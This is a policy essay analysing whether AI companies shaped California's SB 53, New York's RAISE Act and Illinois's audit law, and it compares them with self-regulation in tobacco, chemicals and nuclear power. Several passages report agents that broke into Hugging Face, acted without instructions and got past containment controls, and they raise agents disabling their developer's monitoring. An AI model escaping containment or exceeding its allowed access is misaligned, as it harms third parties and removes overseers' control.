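They failed to save either the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or the test based on computing costs. That test would have covered a company that trains powerful models with investors' money before it has much revenue.

The 72-hour deadline is weaker than it seems, because the final law covers far fewer events than the June text. The June text covered incidents such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final law uses California's definition, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage.

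This change made a practical difference within months. New York's June text would have taken effect in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The agents acted without instructions and got past the controls meant to contain them, so under that text OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to New York within 72 hours of learning about it. But California said SB 53 didn't require a report.

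### Who asked New York to copy California

The requests are easier to trace in New York. Dayen reported in The American Prospect in December 2025 that a representative of Tech:NYC, a trade association, had told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. OpenAI lobbied Hochul for the same change, according to San Francisco Public Press. So did Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

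State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Gounardes also said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that he could not change its mind.

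Hochul's proposal went further than the trade association Tech:NYC had wanted, according to sources who had seen it and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The association had even preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may have had other reasons for her proposal, such as wanting the two states to have the same rules.

Campaign donations don't settle the question either. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who both opposed the bill, held fundraisers for Hochul, but Bores co-hosted one that raised nearly $250,000. A Hochul spokesperson said donations have "no impact on government decisions".

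### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois went further on audits than California or New York. Its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, two years before the audits California dropped would have begun, and Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill. Company support for a bill therefore does not prove that legislators have removed everything expensive from it.

This doesn't show that the companies asked for the audit. They may have accepted it in return for something else, or because they expected to hire outside auditors anyway. The Illinois law has the same low fines as New York's, and a company could reasonably prefer an audit with small fines to large fines without an audit, because the cost of an audit is predictable.

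### Did legislators cut the fines because companies already complied?

The drafting history gives little support to the idea that the fines are low because the laws codify existing practice. The September analysis lists California's lower fine among the changes made for the bill's opponents and doesn't mention existing compliance as a reason. Wiener's office declined to explain the individual edits. In New York, Gounardes called the final deal a pragmatic compromise.

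Legislators also knew about the companies' voluntary commitments before they cut the fines. The July version of SB 53 opened with a statement that AI developers had already promised to create safety protocols and publish risk assessments. Secure AI Project and its allies wrote in their letter of support that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The committee had this letter when it set the maximum fine at $10 million. If existing compliance justified a $1 million maximum in September, it should also have justified one in July.

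Codification can still be a good argument that a small fine does little harm. But it looks like a defense of the result, since the committee gave a political reason for the change.

### How close this comes to proving capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture starts with an account of the public interest. The experts' report to Newsom gives such an account for incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblowers, but it doesn't settle how large a fine should be. The standard also requires evidence that a change left the public worse off, and that the industry intended this and helped cause it. That evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others.

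| Change | Was the public worse off? | Did the industry cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| California limits whistleblower protection | Probably, though a sponsor saw some risk of abuse | Good evidence: companies pressed for limits |
| California narrows reportable incidents | Yes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed | Some evidence: the committee cites opposition, but it is unclear who proposed the wording |
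| California drops audits | Probably, but only from 2030 | Some evidence: the committee cites opposition |
| California cuts the maximum fine | Yes for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations; otherwise doubtful | Some evidence: the committee cites opposition, and trade associations still found $1 million excessive |
| New York replaces its bill with California's text | Yes: smaller fines, fewer reports and no ban on unreasonably risky models | Good evidence: OpenAI and others lobbied for it, but Hochul's own motives are unclear |

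New York's rewrite comes closest to meeting the standard for regulatory capture. Companies and their allies asked for California's text, Governor Hochul proposed it, and the public lost protections that would have mattered in the first year. The case lacks only evidence that Hochul would have acted differently without the lobbying.

In California, industry opposition clearly helped weaken the bill, but there is less evidence about who wanted which change. The fine is one of the weakest examples of harm to the public. The best place to start looking for capture in SB 53 is its definition of a critical safety incident.

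### Concessions as the price of a law

The sponsors' best reply is that a stricter bill might not have become law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after fierce industry opposition, and Wiener could not count on a different result the second time. SB 53 is better than another veto because it has made companies publish safety frameworks that they can be fined for ignoring.

This reply is convincing for the provisions that Wiener left out from the start, such as the new board and the shutdown requirement, but less so for the fine. Newsom had called for severe consequences in his veto message, and the committee had passed the $10 million maximum with no votes against it. The governor's office took part in the later talks, so it may have demanded a lower maximum in private, but it did not demand one publicly.

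The threat was more direct in New York, where Hochul could veto the bill. One source told Lapowsky that the message from her office was "Take it or leave it". She signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Legislators could in principle have refused to pass the amendments and let the stronger text take effect, but they would have broken their agreement with a governor whose signature they would need again.

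Lobbying may also have contributed to Hochul's veto threat, so Bores and Gounardes may have made the best deal they could get while the companies got much of what they wanted from her. Both sponsors treated her signature as a victory, but Gounardes said he would later try to restore what he had lost.

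## Industry influence beyond the state bills

AI companies lobby in Washington and Brussels as well as in the state capitals, hire former officials, and pay for political campaigns. There is plenty of evidence that they do this, but much less that it gets them weaker laws. Some of them have asked for stricter laws, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of capture.

### How companies try to influence AI policy

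Much of this influence happens in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel as important.

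| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, meet them privately and invite them to events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies shape research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones | 9 |
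| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies shape press coverage, which then affects policy | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give officials money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Agenda-setting is the form of industry influence most relevant to the dispute over low fines. A think-tank executive told the researchers that voluntary programs, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, because they would avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors had to catch up.

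If that is right, a law that codifies a company's own policy can be a result of the company's influence, even if the company never asked for a weak law. But legislators may also copy a practice because it is good, and Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation is often beneficial.

The interviews record what experts believed, and their answers may have been affected by the list of channels the researchers showed them before asking which ones mattered. The interviews also took place before any of the three state laws existed. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest requires. They named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

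In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery and hype, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They took 25 that colleagues had already collected because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, but neither figure measures how often companies lobby.

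The cases were also hard to classify. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they couldn't agree on.

The list also covers conduct that Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call regulatory capture, such as breaking copyright law or exaggerating what a product can do. A company may break a law because it failed to get the law changed.

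Even a perfect count of such stories couldn't show how often influence succeeds, because that would also require checking what happened to each rule and why. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much capture occurs, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency goes well beyond their data. The study is more useful as a guide to the arguments surrounding these cases. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

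### What companies tell regulators in public

Companies know more about their models than officials do, so one worry is that they shape regulation by supplying technical evidence nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments to US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments, each at least two pages long, on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

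Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Counting only research articles, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses.

The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organizations produced 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

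This is decent evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments, but weak evidence about their overall influence. A company may rely on its reputation instead of citing research, or make its case in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether comments changed any rules, partly because many of the consultations haven't led to rules yet.

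Research on federal rules in general has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text. But a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length and then reject it.

Public comments are also among the easiest forms of influence to study. If companies got what they wanted in the private talks that led to the final edits to SB 53, a study of public comments would miss it.

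### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Wei and colleagues cite. Companies therefore had far more access than anyone else, though the figures don't show what they gained from it.

The evidence about some of their requests is better. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not in themselves "high-risk", a category with strict duties under the AI Act. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put them in that category. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied similarly, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's request mattered.

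The French company Mistral also wanted an exemption. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for the company after leaving government. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the most advanced models.

Yet the final Act is stricter than any of the American frontier laws. Heavy lobbying is therefore a poor predictor of a weak law, though the Act might have been stricter still without it. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from documents it had obtained that lobbying had reduced companies' safety obligations and won exemptions for key products. Documents are better evidence than a count of meetings because they can show what a company asked for, but they usually don't show whether officials would have made the same choice anyway.

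The dispute continued over the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about 1,000 participants, but the model providers also got their own workshops with the lead drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory called this privileged access. The Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to these companies.

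Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found the code became weaker with each draft, until protections for human rights were optional. Comparing drafts can show that a text got weaker, as it did for SB 53, but showing that companies were responsible requires more evidence. The drafters may have thought that other parts of the Act protected these rights better.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the finished code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so any influence the companies had on the code did not make it fully acceptable to all of them.

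### The campaign to replace the state laws

A single act of Congress could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a company that wants weaker rules has a strong reason to seek federal preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, writes that the moratorium would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing". It failed, but the campaign for federal preemption continued.

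President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Birhane and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as banning those laws.

In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that a White House aide named Baasch had worked with David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan to promote preemption in Congress. Krishnan is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the super PAC Leading the Future. So people from the industry were working inside government for a policy that the industry was also paying to promote. That is more suspicious than an ordinary lobbying meeting, but a president who dislikes regulation would probably choose advisers who agree, whether or not companies asked for them.

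The most serious federal bill doesn't look like a simple gift to the companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was still a discussion draft when Bullock analyzed it in July. Some of its transparency duties copy SB 53 almost word for word. It would also:

- let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks
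- create a system of licensed outside auditors
- give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the job of running both programs

In return, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

Bullock considers these the best federal rules for frontier AI proposed so far. He points out that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and that federal officials could demand more. He also expects Illinois's auditors to compete for business by being lenient with the companies that pay them, which federal licensing could prevent.

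He still thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good. Courts would probably read the preemption clause as covering more than the three frontier laws, so states would lose other protections too. It is also unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on preemption. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, sees this as a plan to take away the states' power to regulate, according to Common Dreams' *Who Are the Biggest AI Villains?*.

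OpenAI's approach makes the details of SB 53 more important, because if Congress copied the law's fines and barred states from going further, the $1 million maximum that California chose in 2025 would apply nationwide. The campaign has not succeeded so far. Congress was still deadlocked in August, and the state laws remain in place.

### Money for lobbying and elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The Revolving Door Project reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about half an hour, so the amount is weak evidence of how much the company expects to gain.

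Election spending is much larger. Birhane and colleagues report that technology investors and executives pledged tens of millions of dollars to super PACs that promote industry-friendly policies. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. By contrast, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

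Donations are good evidence of what donors want, but they often go to politicians who already agree with the donor. Donors may also want more than one thing. Brockman, for example, has pushed for both faster data center construction and reverse federalism.

Spending has not protected Anthropic from the federal government either. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. This suggests that Anthropic does not have firm control over its regulators.

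### When officials and experts join AI companies

The Financial News (2026) reported in September that academics and policy experts worried about how AI companies' hiring would affect future regulation. Some examples appear in the Carnegie report on SB 53's list of contributors. Ziosi and colleagues note that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI, and Michael Chen at California's Office of Emergency Services.

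Cuéllar's move looks the most suspicious because he co-led the expert group whose June 2025 report Wiener used as the basis for SB 53. He became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. He later left the trust to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations, as Anthropic announced.

But the experts' report advised against the kind of size threshold that Anthropic wanted. The dates of Cuéllar's jobs don't show that Anthropic influenced his public work or that he has influenced the government since. The first claim would require evidence that the prospect of a job affected his advice, and the second would require a government decision that changed because of him.

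Dean Ball's move to OpenAI shows that a well-connected hire can backfire. He had been a senior adviser on AI at the White House, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. In June he told Axios that he would lead a new team on OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, a senior administration official and an adviser attacked his views on regulation, which Axios said could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the government (*Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026).

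OpenAI also hired Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, as its vice president of global policy in January (Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026)). She presumably knows how the governor's office works and whom to contact there. But she left that office years before California's frontier AI bills, so the job can't have been a reward for weakening them.

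Anthropic has recruited from both American parties. The Revolving Door Project notes that the company hired several national security officials from the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that in February the company appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

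People also move from AI companies into government. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department dropped him during the hiring process and chose Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term.

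Britain tries to limit the risk with temporary lobbying bans. Former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic. The committee that reviews such appointments barred both men from lobbying for two years, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. The bans make it harder for them to use their contacts, but they can still tell a company how ministers think, which City AM suggests is a large part of what the companies pay for.

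The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much these moves matter. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A small pool of experts is an innocent explanation for many of the moves, but it also means that officials who expect their next job to come from one of a handful of companies have a reason not to offend any of them, even without an offer.

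One way to test this would be to compare the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of similar officials who didn't, since a list of job changes isn't enough on its own.

### Anthropic proposes larger fines

Companies sometimes ask for stronger laws. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal aimed mainly at Congress that goes much further than SB 53.

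| | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with worldwide revenue and repeat violations |
| Outside evaluation | None | Within six months, with a published review |
| Power to block models | None | Several options, including a ban on releasing more models until the company corrects its violations |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable |
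| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety employees | Anyone who reports in good faith |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |

The proposal would restore some provisions that California's legislators removed, including protection for contractors and the duty to report every theft of model weights. It would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if they have little revenue.

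However, it leaves out the percentage of revenue that a company would have to pay. With revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would face a maximum fine of $6.8 million at 0.01%, but about $2 billion at the EU's 3%.

Anthropic also kept most of SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face the following month, which caused no deaths or injuries, might still not have been reportable.

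If Anthropic was sincere, it had concluded that its models were becoming dangerous and that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic also asked for terms that a company trying only to escape state laws would not ask for. The new rules would apply to Anthropic itself, and its fines would grow as fast as its revenue. It opposed preemption unless a federal law was at least as strong as its proposal, and it didn't want compliance with that law to protect companies from lawsuits.

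The proposal can be read as a strategic move that carried little risk for Anthropic. Congress was unlikely to pass it soon, and in the meantime the company could look responsible. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, while Congress was discussing a deal on preemption. Mandatory evaluations might also burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

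Both readings could be true. The proposal is still evidence that Anthropic doesn't want low fines, because a company that did would have little reason to propose basing them on revenue. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2025, when California was cutting the fines in SB 53. Support for a bill that set a specific percentage would be more convincing, especially if Anthropic's lobbyists defended the percentage in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

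### OpenAI asks California to tighten SB 53

OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. It opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, not just after release. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

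This would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not have covered agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because they would not have attacked anyone else. As The Next Web describes it, the request also didn't include higher fines.

OpenAI may have made the request sincerely, after learning from a frightening mistake. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said he also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticized the company, welcomed the request because many policymakers still don't realize that a model can be dangerous before its release.

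A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure and asked for a rule to present itself as part of the solution. A Business Insider journalist observed that the company could boast about how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, when a new rule had little chance of becoming law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

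OpenAI's conduct without a legal duty is better evidence of its sincerity than the request itself. In August it hadn't said whether it would monitor models during training if California left the law unchanged. In October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reported that OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. That supports the view that the request was sincere, although OpenAI could stop this monitoring at any time, and by then California's Attorney General was investigating the company.

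## When other industries backed or ran their own regulation

American tobacco, chemical, nuclear, banking and aircraft companies all backed or helped run their own regulation before Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules on themselves. The results ranged from very good to disastrous. The earlier companies' support was a poor guide to the results, which were easier to predict from why they gave it and who was checking on them.

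### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all American cigarettes and supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it. They argued that a small brand needs advertising and new products to win customers from a big one, so the law's limits on both would lock in Philip Morris's lead.

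Philip Morris had been preparing for regulation for a decade. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of documents that came out in lawsuits, describes an internal presentation from 1999, when the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. The presentation suggested that it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on open scientific questions, such as which components of smoke matter and how to measure a reduction in harm. That year the FDA commissioned a scientific report on the subject, and the company began planning how to get involved.

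Tobacco companies long promoted voluntary agreements on labels and marketing that they knew were ineffective, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which cites a company's 1989 strategic plan. The agreements helped them head off mandatory rules and gave them access to governments.

The 2009 law was mandatory, but it had weaknesses that suited the industry. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical analysis of the law, points out that it stopped states from setting their own standards for tobacco products, except on fire safety. States had developed fire safety standards for cigarettes while the industry was blocking federal ones. The law also made the FDA consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. The analysis predicted that these requirements would lead to years of lawsuits.

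Cigarette makers sued for years, though the best-known lawsuits relied on their right to free speech. The law required pictures of the harms of smoking on half of the front and back of every pack. The FDA proposed a set of images in 2011, and a court struck them down in 2012. The agency issued 11 new ones in 2020, and the cigarette makers won another delay in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

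Philip Morris still had about half of the market ten years after the law passed. Over the same decade, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% to 14%. Neither figure shows the law's effect, since Philip Morris already dominated the market and smoking had been falling since the 1960s. But they show that a law's biggest corporate supporter can keep its position while public health improves. Even if the rivals were right about why Philip Morris wanted the law, the many health groups that supported it may have been right that it was worth having.

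The comparison with frontier AI is loose. Philip Morris was defending its share of a shrinking market, while the leading AI companies are competing in a growing one. The FDA also had decades of statistics on smoking deaths, and regulators have nothing similar for AI catastrophes. The closest parallel is preemption. If Congress made SB 53 a national standard and barred states from going further, it would repeat the part of the tobacco law that critics disliked most.

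### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, including those that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The main trade association for American chemical companies introduced Responsible Care in 1989, a set of codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes listed over 100 management practices but left each company to set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that using less paper in its offices was enough for a company to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Members graded their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company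 that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks worked in much the same way before SB 53.

King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires American factories to file each year, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

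Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress that had little to do with the program.

A comparison like this can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to cut pollution join, the program will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. If Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer test.

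This early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several specifications, members' air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to similar plants, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's normal improvement. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), extended the sample to 3,278 plants.

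The method assumes that a company's plants don't share much pollution-reducing technology. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the program. Still, two teams using different methods both found no benefit.

The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a plant that emits slightly too much every day does not. King and Lenox make the related point that the companies had set out to protect their shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think instead of what its members do.

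Frontier AI companies may likewise work hard to prevent an incident that would horrify the public, but put much less effort into problems that outsiders can't see.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the critical research by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The disappointing pollution results all come from before 2005, so they are evidence against self-regulation without outside checks but provide little evidence about the later program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion in the same way.

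SB 53 is stronger than the early Responsible Care program because a company can be fined for ignoring its own framework. But outsiders could check chemical companies' emissions in a federal database. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is currently one of them.

### Nuclear power and its private inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, American utilities feared for their whole industry. The public could choose to get its electricity from other sources, so a second accident might have closed every company's reactors. One chief executive told the others that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

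That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described these inspections in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. About 20 people visit each site every two years. Some are permanent inspectors and others are on loan from utilities, but never from the one being inspected. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review, and grade the plant from one to five.

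Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a four has to explain it to the others on the spot. One executive called the system "management by embarrassment". A five means a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

A low grade costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it, because the utilities' mutual insurance company charges lower premiums for the plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its coverage.

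INPO keeps the grades from the public, which is the opposite of how SB 53 is supposed to work. It originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame bad performers. But chief executives worried about how the reports might affect them, and the inspectors began to write in vague, diplomatic language. Taylor and Wolak report that INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its head says this made discussions more candid.

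Illinois will face the same problem in 2028, when auditors' reports on frontier developers become public. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may soften its criticism if the public will read its report. But secrecy would be worse in Illinois than in the nuclear industry, because no expert regulator would read the reports in the public's place. INPO, by contrast, meets the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

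The NRC also gives INPO much of its power. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the owner's chief executive, but the problems continued. The plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. Peer pressure also mattered a good deal. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several of the owner's top managers lost their jobs.

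American nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns are rarer, and workers' collective exposure to radiation has fallen sharply. The average plant produced 91% of its maximum output in 2010, up from less than half in the early 1970s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Taylor and Wolak give it much of the credit, but they also list changes in federal oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded plants for staying in operation. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found another cause. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent power producers, and safety improved after the sales. All the utilities belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists,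 an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

I still consider INPO the best precedent for the accord that six technology companies signed in September. Elon Musk's description of the accord, "grading each other's homework", also fits INPO rather well.

But the accord lacks most of what made INPO effective. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010. The NRC, which backed it, had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion a year, around 100 times what New York has budgeted to carry out the RAISE Act. The NRC can also shut down a reactor, while the three state laws give no state official the power to shut down a frontier model.

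AI companies also have more to gain from cutting corners than nuclear utilities did. For most of INPO's early history, regulators set the price of electricity, so a utility couldn't profit much by running a reactor too hard, and it lost nothing by sharing safety methods with a utility in another state. Taylor and Wolak worry that this is changing, because a plant that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sometimes sell its power for $3,000. Hausman's results suggest that the profit motive can also improve safety, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown. A frontier model with a dangerous flaw, however, may keep earning money until the flaw causes an incident.

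It is also unclear whether an incident at one AI company hurts the others. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, yet Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by about 14% in October. Customers don't seem to have punished the industry so far. A much worse incident might change that, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

### The investment banks that volunteered for supervision

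In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary program for the largest investment banks. A bank that joined could calculate how much capital its brokerage needed using its own mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula. In return, the SEC could supervise the whole group, including parts it had never regulated.

The banks had practical reasons to volunteer. The models gave them better capital treatment, and the European Union was about to restrict foreign banks that had no supervisor for the whole group.

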